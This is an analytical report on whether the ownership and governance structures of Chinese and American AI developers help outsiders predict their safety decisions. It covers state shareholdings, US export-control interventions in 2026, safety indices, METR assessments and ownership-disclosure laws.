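Central, provincial and city governments in China invest in technology companies, often through funds set up as limited partnerships. The general partner manages the fund's investments and votes its shares, while the limited partners provide most of the money and share the profits. A government body that joins as a limited partner usually has no direct vote in the companies the fund invests in.

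These investors do not all want the same thing. In early 2025 the state-owned Huafa Group, based in the city of Zhuhai, invested 500 million yuan in the model developer Zhipu, shortly after a Hangzhou city fund did. The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm* describes cities as competing to back promising AI startups. A city that wants a successful local company has reason to favour fast growth, even if national security officials would prefer more caution.

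Special management shares, often called golden shares, give the state more influence for less money. The stake is usually 1% of a company or one of its subsidiaries. According to Sayari (2026), which sells corporate ownership data, these shares began as a way to let media companies raise private and foreign money while the government kept some control. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to the NZ Herald. The law professor Angela Zhang, quoted in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, says the stakes in ByteDance and Sina let the government appoint a director, veto important decisions and influence content.

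Other governments use golden shares too. Britain's share in Royal Mail lets it block the company from moving its headquarters or tax residence, according to Caixin's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026). The rights attached to many of the Chinese stakes are much less clear.

The Communist Party also has branches inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work, so most large Chinese companies have one. A letter about Chinese companies listed in the United States, published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott, accepts that branches are typical but argues that the party's legal and political powers mean no Chinese company is truly private. Even if that is right, it hardly helps a forecaster predict, for example, when a developer will release a model, because it applies equally to every Chinese developer.

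Offshore holding companies make it harder to see who owns what. Many Chinese startups have a Cayman Islands holding company at the top of the group. Where Chinese law restricts foreign ownership, the offshore company may control the Chinese business through contracts instead of shares, in what is called a variable interest entity (VIE). WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by another seller of ownership data, explains that government bodies hold their shares in the Chinese operating company, whose register is public, while venture investors hold theirs in the offshore company, whose register usually is not. An outsider who reads only the Chinese register therefore misses much of the private investment.

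Chinese regulators have become wary of VIE structures. Only 28 of the 470 offshore listings they have approved under rules introduced in 2023 used VIEs, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026). Pressure from regulators is making some developers' ownership easier to understand, though the regulators' reasons have little to do with AI safety.

### Government links at four Chinese developers

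The table grades the main alleged links by evidence. A link is documented if a company record or filing shows it, inferred if somebody has deduced it from such records, and asserted if the evidence for it is not public.

| Developer | Alleged link | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China Mobile, China Telecom and other state-backed companies have invested | Documented | Company registration records |
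| DeepSeek | A national AI fund has votes that other outside investors lack | Inferred | The fund invested directly, the others through the founder's partnership |
| Moonshot | Eighteen government bodies own 18.1% of its Chinese company | Inferred | WireScreen's calculation from filed holdings |
| Zhipu | Government bodies own 4.9% and Tsinghua University 3.5% | Documented | Stock market prospectus |
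| Zhipu | Its research advances China's military modernisation | Asserted | US trade restriction |
| Alibaba | A fund set up by the internet regulator owns 1% of a subsidiary | Documented | Business records |
| Alibaba | One of the regulator's officials sits on that subsidiary's board | Inferred | A director and an official have the same name |
| Alibaba | It aids China's military | Asserted | US officials and members of Congress |

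DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has accepted state money while giving up almost no votes. In the first outside funding round, in June 2026, investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages, as The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reported. Only the national AI fund, with 0.28% of the company, was exempt. In the second round, 31 investors joined another partnership, which owns about 17.3% of DeepSeek. They have no votes either, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026).

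Liang remains in charge of the second partnership, even though its registration record shows that a company he controls cut its share from 83.33% to 0.0001%. That company is still the general partner, and Liang owns 99% of it, as 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. A reader who looked only at the change in shares might wrongly conclude that he had handed control to Tencent, China Mobile and the other new partners.

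State investors provided 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, compared with 2% in the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) noted that DeepSeek had not disclosed details of the round. But registration records support much of the claim, showing that China Mobile, Citic Securities and China Telecom alone contributed about 18% of the partnership's capital.

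If the 27% figure is right, state investors in this round own about 4.7% of DeepSeek (27% of 17.3%), a stake that carries no votes. The new shares diluted the national fund's direct stake to about 0.23%. An outsider who counted the state's whole stake as voting power would overstate its formal votes about twentyfold. WireScreen put Liang's economic interest at 81.6% in August. If he bought none of the new shares, it would have fallen to about 67%, but he would still decide almost every vote.

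WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, to government bodies, although Moonshot's own register makes the company look entirely private. WireScreen followed each shareholder back through its owners and multiplied the stakes at every step. If a fund owned 10% of Moonshot and a city owned 20% of the fund, the city's share would be 2%. The national pension fund accounts for about two-fifths of the 18.1%, and the rest is spread among 17 other bodies, including the city governments of Shenzhen and Yangzhou.

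The 18.1% measures a claim on value, not votes. If the government bodies are limited partners, fund managers normally vote the shares, so the state could have no votes from it. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, held 51.8% of the Chinese company in August. The company told investors in May that it would dismantle its offshore structure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). It has since filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. A published prospectus would let outsiders check WireScreen's estimate.

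Zhipu's published ownership figures show that eight shareholders who act together hold 30.2% of the company, far more than the government bodies and Tsinghua University combined. The US Commerce Department nevertheless put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to export American technology to it. A committee can add a company to the list by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously (Federal Register, 2025). Zhipu said that it strongly opposed the decision and that there was no factual basis for it, according to a translation by Geopolitechs.

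Alibaba's golden shares are in parts of the group that have little to do with its Qwen models. The internet regulator's fund bought 1% of a Guangzhou subsidiary in January 2023 to tighten control over content on the Youku video service and the UCWeb browser, people familiar with the deal told the NZ Herald. Asia Fund Managers reported that a state-owned media group also took 1% of a Youku company in Shanghai and appointed a director. Knowing about a right to review content might help an outsider predict whether Youku will remove a film, but it would be very little help in predicting whether Alibaba would hold back a model that was dangerously good at cyberattacks.

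The claims about Alibaba and the military are harder to check. The House China Select Committee (2025) cited reports in December that a senior Pentagon official wanted Alibaba on a list of companies that aid China's military. The Pentagon added the company in June 2026, according to WireScreen. Alibaba has denied being a Chinese military company.

### Chinese powers that need no stake

None of these accounts links a government shareholding to a decision to release or withhold a model. Chinese regulators have a more direct way to delay a new chatbot, whoever owns its developer. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion.

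Meta's purchase of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, shows how far China's power over AI developers can reach beyond its shareholdings. Manus had Chinese origins but had moved to Singapore. On 27 April 2026, China's foreign investment review office blocked the deal in a one-line announcement, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal, and advises investors that moving a company offshore no longer protects technology developed in China.

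An ownership chart would have been misleading because it would have shown one foreign company buying another. Knowing where Manus had developed its technology was more useful. The decision concerned a takeover rather than the safety of a model, but a government that can undo a completed sale could probably also discourage a model's release.

### Gulf investors in American developers

MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the three American developers with the most unusual ownership. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Announcements of the funding rounds generally named the investors without disclosing the size of their stakes or any special rights.

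Gulf funds' ordinary shares can give them little formal power, because others control the boards of all three developers. A private contract could still give a fund information or a veto, particularly at OpenAI, which has not yet had to publish a prospectus.

The Gulf states may have more influence as hosts of data centres than as shareholders. OpenAI and its partners have planned a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. If a developer depended on such a site, the local government could interrupt its computing power without voting any shares. An outsider would need to read energy and construction contracts as well as shareholder lists to estimate that risk.

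### Washington's interventions in the summer of 2026

The United States began with a policy that looked voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities and called for a framework under which developers would share their most advanced models with the government before release. This access could begin up to 30 days ahead, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement.

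| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| Late June | The department lets selected partners use Anthropic's restricted technology again |
| 26 June | OpenAI confirms that it will limit GPT-5.6 at first to organisations vetted by the government |
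| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions on Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available worldwide again |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes the testing framework but does not publish it |

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States.

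Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most advanced model, and Fable 5 was the version open to the public. The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Even an outsider who had read the letter in advance could have underestimated its effect by assuming American customers would keep their access.

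OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, not under an order. It had not planned the restriction beforehand, according to a Politico report relayed in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the arrangement only after leaks and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Without the leaks, outsiders might have credited OpenAI with more caution than it had shown and expected the same caution in its next release.

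Officials gave outsiders little basis for predicting their next decisions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action against Anthropic and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which assurances had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government was using an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approvals (PYMNTS).

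The testing framework might have clarified the rules, but the administration declined to make it public, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that officials were still refusing to release information about it in early November. Developers cannot provide the missing information by publishing their charters and shareholder agreements, because the framework is a government document.

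These events also make the later government review of GPT-6 Astra look less voluntary, because OpenAI had seen in June how quickly the Commerce Department could restrict a rival's models.

### What would have helped a forecaster in June?

Nobody could have predicted the letter of 12 June from a complete list of Anthropic's shareholders. The government was worried about what the models could do and who could use them. Its relations with Anthropic were already bad, and in February it had barred federal agencies from using the company's products. But the government could also intervene without a comparable dispute, as it did when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The best clue that this request was coming was the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier.

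The June order's legal effect was also hard to predict, as two readings of it show. An analysis in Just Security, a publication on law and national security, accepted that the order created no licensing system and predicted that courts would stop any permit scheme that lacked a basis in existing law. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, took the actions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its writer's argument, made when Trump signed the order, that it would work as compulsory licensing in practice.

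The second forecast fitted June's events better. That doesn't make the first wrong about the law, because the Commerce Department relied on export controls instead of the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented and legally questionable. The restrictions ended after 18 days, which left courts little time to rule on it. A forecaster had to consider what officials might try and how soon anyone could stop them, neither of which depends on who owns the developer.

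Leaving the government out can worsen a forecast. Suppose management has a 10% chance of holding back a model, and the government has an independent 20% chance of restricting it. The chance that the public does not get full access on time is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. An outsider who studies only the company and forecasts 0.10 can expect a Brier score of 0.234 (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for one who includes the government and forecasts 0.28. The 20% figure is only an illustration, because June's two interventions show that the risk is real but are too few and too close together to give a reliable rate.

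### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions on how it could use the company's models and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defence work.

Anthropic challenged the label and got conflicting rulings. In August 2026, a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).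 On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic's published limits on military use would have been a much better warning of this dispute than its shareholder list. Information about ownership might have been more useful for predicting how the company would respond. Anthropic's structure partly shields it from investors' complaints about lost sales, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected it to fight, but might have concluded the same from its public statements alone.

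The dispute also makes developers' safety policies harder to predict. A government customer can punish a developer for keeping safeguards that other outsiders would welcome, and the appeals court treated the developer's continuing influence over its models as part of the danger. Another developer that wants defence contracts may therefore write looser limits from the start. Outsiders would see only the published policy and could not tell that fear of the government had shaped it.

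### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, the US government's codebreaking and electronic spying agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

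The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced no pause. It described restrictions on access to the findings and new safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop attacks. Less than six months earlier, OpenAI had agreed to the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6, so a forecaster who expected it to accept every government request would have been wrong. The Foundation appointed OpenAI's directors on both occasions, so a change of control cannot explain the different answers. The requests did differ, since limiting GPT-5.6 postponed sales of one model, while a pause would have stopped a whole line of research.

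## How do outside safety assessments treat ownership?

Public ratings give ownership little weight and rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. Evaluators with access to a company's internal data learn much more, but mainly about its models and research rather than who makes its decisions. No published study appears to have examined whether knowing more about ownership helps outsiders predict safety decisions.

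### What the ratings count

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator, "Company Structure & Mandate", measures whether a company's legal form, owners and duties let it put safety ahead of profit. It belongs to the governance domain, whose other three indicators all concern whistleblowing.

The institute averages the six domains, so governance makes up a sixth of the overall score. The seven outside reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If they weighted the four governance indicators equally, company structure would account for about 4% of the overall score. The published findings on governance cover only whistleblowing, so the true weight may be lower.

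The institute also gave its reviewers few facts about ownership. For Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), the whole entry on company structure is "For-profit company". These entries leave out Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta and Liang Wenfeng's control of DeepSeek. The entry on Anthropic repeats text from the summer 2025 edition and describes the trust's power over the board as still growing.

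Reviewers learned more about who can stop a release when they graded companies' safety frameworks, which are written policies on severe risks. They noted, for example, that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment and that xAI's does not define who has authority to decide.

The index uses public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The survey covers whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices but has no section on ownership. A company that does not answer the survey therefore loses little on company structure but can lose a lot on whistleblowing, where missing information scores zero. Google has not published its whistleblowing policy but described it in the survey and scored 5.6 out of 10, close to Anthropic's 5.7. DeepSeek, which did not answer the survey, scored zero.

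SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates developers' published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The governance criteria include "risk ownership", which means responsibility for managing a risk, not shareholding. The ratings rely on published policies, so a developer cannot avoid one by ignoring a questionnaire, but a developer without a framework falls outside the study. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

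Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures what companies disclose about building and deploying their models, so it largely leaves out ownership. The 13 companies in its December 2025 edition scored 41 on average, down 17 points from the year before. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers wrote the other six, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). IBM, an ordinary listed company, scored highest with 95, while Anthropic did not submit a report despite its unusual governance. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

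AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses how AI developers try to prevent catastrophic risks. The project was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it predates OpenAI's restructuring, SpaceX's purchase of xAI and Anthropic's listing. Anyone using it in December 2026 would have to check the ownership of all three developers.

### Removing governance from the scores

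The Future of Life Institute publishes overall scores as numbers but domain scores only as letters. It appears to round down, so a B means a score from 3.0 up to just under 3.3. These ranges are enough to estimate how much governance affects the overall score. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 implies a total of 15.96 across six domains. Without its B for governance, its average across the other five would be between 2.53 and 2.59.

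| Developer | Governance grade | Published score | Score without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 2.66 | 2.53–2.59 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.28–2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 2.01 | 2.01–2.07 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.24–1.32 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.64–0.78 |

None of the nine companies changes rank, although Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to between 0.20 and 0.32. Company structure alone has even less effect. With equal weights, raising a company from an F to an A on that indicator would add only 0.17 to its overall score.

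Governance grades can still change the order of companies with similar overall scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI a C- for governance, above Google DeepMind's D, a month before it became public that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. If xAI's governance score had been zero, its overall score would have fallen from 1.23 to between 0.90 and 0.95, below Meta's 1.06. The error about xAI's legal status probably accounted for only part of the C-, if any, because the governance grade also covered whistleblowing.

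### What internal access adds

METR has assessed developers with far more information than the public ratings use. In the pilot exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies withheld nothing from publication that was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The four companies have very different owners, so granting access does not seem to require a particular ownership structure.

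METR studied Anthropic more closely in the autumn to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements of how the company trains its models, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. The list does not mention board papers or agreements about who makes safety decisions.

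METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them.

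The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how much hidden technical facts can matter to a forecast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and included a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

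METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models.

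An outsider trying to predict that declaration would have learned much more from the private risk report than from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had published two weeks before. Even METR's conclusion alone would have helped, although no outsider could check the evidence for it.

Hidden technical facts are also likely to stay hidden for longer, because competitors could use them. Before Anthropic's listing, stock market rules forced it to publish how its trustees can remove a director, which is of little use to a rival. No similar rule made it publish METR's evidence. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business committee, asked for the full report. White (2026) explained Anthropic's refusal on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that the redactions make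 METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Assessors with access can also expose weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. But a company can choose which assessors to admit. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute in September. Payments can compromise assessors' independence too, and the 2026 AI Safety Index includes questions for companies about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators.

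### Few forecasts to learn from

Forecasters have tried to predict both the pace of AI progress and developers' decisions, and skill at one may not carry over to the other. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate of overall acceleration. That miss does not show how well Greenblatt would predict a delayed release. Similarly, someone who can work out a company's ownership, as loops mostly did for Anthropic, may not be able to predict its safety decisions.

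Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus let people assign probabilities to future events, so a researcher could start building a record from their resolved questions. The researcher would have to separate questions about deliberate safety decisions from those that depend mostly on technical progress. For example, a model may miss its expected release date because engineers had not finished it, and the forecast would then be little evidence of the developer's caution.

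Outside researchers can struggle even to establish whether a developer made a decision. On 30 November a British MP asked the government about Anthropic's "decision" to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), neither confirmed nor denied a pause. Without confirmation from Anthropic or another well-placed source, a researcher could not fairly score a forecast about the pause.

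### The case that ownership hardly matters

Many outsiders might reasonably ignore ownership and instead study models' capabilities, competition between developers, and what developers' leaders say. The decisions in the table mostly support this approach.

| Safety decision | What would have helped a forecaster most | Value of ownership facts |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers weaken their pledges to pause | Pressure from competitors | Low |
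| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US officials' concern about the models | Low |
| OpenAI delays Astra | Tests of its skill at cyberattacks | Probably low |
| OpenAI's safety committee twice requests a delay | The committee's powers and members | Possibly high |
| Anthropic declares that AI is accelerating its progress enough to meet a threshold | Internal research data | Low |

The weakened pledges are the best evidence for the objection. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger limit. They made these similar changes despite differences in ownership and control, which involve a trust at Anthropic, a nonprofit at OpenAI, a large listed company at Google DeepMind and a founder with a voting majority at Meta. Some explicitly made their commitments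 depend on what competitors do. All four had also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

A company's legal form is also a poor guide to its safety practices. The index lists both Google DeepMind and Mistral as for-profit companies, but their overall scores are 2.01 and 0.33. That gap is more than six times the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose formal governance differs much more.

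The objection relies too much on leaders' statements. The institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on regulation, and it called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for safety practice. However, Anthropic's early explanation of why it needed to compete did help predict its later policy. A forecaster should probably give more weight to a leader's reasons for continuing than to a promise to stop.

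The table may understate the importance of ownership, because outsiders mostly hear about decisions that companies or governments announce. They learned of the OpenAI committee's requests only through court testimony. If boards and trustees usually act by quietly asking for another month of tests, most of their influence would be missing from the public record. Outsiders also don't know who caused the Astra delay, so the low value of ownership facts in that case is partly a guess.

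Ownership also helps identify which leader's views matter. Musk's attitude to risk is a useful guide to Grok because no other shareholder can remove him. A chief executive whom an independent board can dismiss needs a different analysis, even if both leaders say the same things. The objection is therefore strongest for pressures that affect every developer, and weaker when the people who could make the decision disagree.

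### How to test it

An experiment could measure the value of ownership facts directly. Researchers would recruit 120 experienced forecasters, randomly assign them to four groups of 30, and give every group the same short news summary for each question.

| Group | Additional material |
|---|---|
| News only | Unrelated background about the company |
| Technical | Model test results and safety reports |
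| Governance | Charters, voting rights, trust agreements and release procedures |
| Combined | Selected technical and governance documents |

All groups would have the same reading time, so that no group could score better just by spending longer on a question. The researchers would write the questions before each decision and cover every developer with a published safety framework. They might ask whether a company will release a named model by 31 March, declare by June that a model has crossed a threshold, or remove a particular commitment by the end of the year. They would also set the rules in advance for confirming each outcome, and publish a list of the questions they had to discard.

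The main measure would be the Brier score of each group's median forecast. The combined group should do no better than the technical group if the objection is right, but better if ownership matters, mainly on contested decisions at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where several bodies have some power. Governance documents should help less with forecasts about SpaceX, because most forecasters already know who is in charge there.

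The researchers could also test the effects of complexity and opacity separately. To test complexity, they would give some forecasters a one-page explanation of who decides instead of the original documents. If those forecasters did better, the documents' difficulty was part of the problem. To test opacity, they would ask two groups about Anthropic, giving one only the documents that were public before its prospectus came out on 26 October and the other the prospectus as well. This test would need participants who did not already know what the prospectus contained.

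The number of decisions needed depends on how much the governance documents improve the score. A rough formula is:

Decisions needed = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the improvement ÷ average improvement)²

The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The table applies the formula to three cases from the earlier Brier score example. It assumes that governance documents fully reveal who makes the decisions and that forecasters know which way each decision-maker leans.

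| Chance that the board decides | Chance of a halt by board / management | Average improvement | Standard deviation | Contested decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.1225 | 0.247 | About 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.0441 | 0.202 | About 165 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.0025 | 0.049 | About 3,100 |

The middle row is closest to the published policies, under which management usually decides. If eight developers each made five contested decisions a year, the study would take about four years. If only one question in five were contested, and governance documents made no difference to the others, the study would need about 855 questions in total.

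These figures are probably too low, because real documents show only imperfectly who makes a decision, and decisions by the same company are not independent. Recruiting more forecasters would barely help, because there are too few decisions to forecast. Researchers could get results sooner by asking forecasters to name who would make each decision, but they could seldom check the answers, since developers rarely disclose who ordered a delay.

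## What disclosure would help outsiders predict better?

Outsiders would probably gain most from a short public statement of who can approve or stop a release and a record of how those people have used that power. No current rule requires both. US securities law and New York's new register mainly cover owners. California and the European Union ask developers how they make decisions, but California accepts vague answers, and the fullest answers in Europe go only to the regulator.

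| Rule | Main duty | What or whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Listed companies name holders of more than 5% of any class of voting stock | OpenAI and DeepSeek, which are private, and owners of non-voting shares |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish how risk reviews form "part of the decision to deploy a frontier model" | Developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less |
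| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Private developers name owners of "a five percent or greater interest" | Most owners of listed developers, such as Anthropic |
| EU code of practice | Tell the regulator how the developer decided to proceed with a model | Meta, which refused to sign, and the general public |
| US register of beneficial owners | Some foreign companies report their foreign owners | Every American developer |

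### Rules about owners

The 5% test for listed companies, set by Item 403 of Regulation S-K, counts only voting stock, which is why Anthropic could leave Amazon and Google out of its list of principal holders. Listed companies must also report most changes to their charters within four business days, so SpaceX could not quietly change its own legal form as xAI did in 2024. But this duty does not cover the charters of subsidiaries, and xAI is now a subsidiary of SpaceX.

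A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the shares are in another name. The Corporate Transparency Act required many American companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In August 2026 the Treasury permanently ended this requirement for US companies and said it would delete the data it held on Americans (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Only some companies formed abroad and registered in the United States still have to report (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*).

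This cutback did little direct harm to people who assess AI developers, because the register was never open to the public and the act had always exempted large operating companies. It more likely removed information about small holding companies, such as the one through which Anthropic's founders vote, but only officials and some banks would have received that information.

Under the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement disclosing its ownership (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If the parent is listed, the threshold rises to 50%.

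The act does not define "interest", so the thresholds could refer to votes or to a share of profits. The list would differ for several developers depending on which is meant.

| Developer | Names New York would probably receive | What the list would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and any other holder of at least 5% | The Foundation's sole right to appoint directors |
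| Anthropic | Nobody if profits count; the founders' company if votes count | The trust's power to elect most of the board |
| xAI | SpaceX, and also Elon Musk if votes count | Who approves new versions of Grok |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company | Who sits on any internal review board |
| DeepSeek, if the act covers it | Liang Wenfeng and the partnership of second-round investors | The national AI fund, apparently the only outside investor with votes |

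When Anthropic went public in November, the list of owners it must give New York became shorter. As a private company, it would have had to name Amazon and Google. Outsiders lose little, because Anthropic's prospectus contains far more than New York's form would have. But the 50% threshold for listed companies is a poor choice when shares carry unequal votes, since a person can control such a company with a small fraction of its stock.

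Even a complete list of owners might not reach the public. The act requires the state's new AI office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but it is unclear whether that list must include their owners. A developer that fails to file or to correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The ban on operating without a statement is a much stronger deterrent.

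New York's office could perhaps ask more useful questions without a new law, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It might ask for the developer's legal form and which people or bodies can stop a release, although a developer could argue that this goes beyond what legislators intended. The office is very new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. The office has since opened registration, and *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November.

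### Rules about the release decision

Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects. The list, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, includes "internal governance practices" and the review of risks before a model's release, but not ownership. The law does not explicitly require the framework to name the person or body with the final say. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

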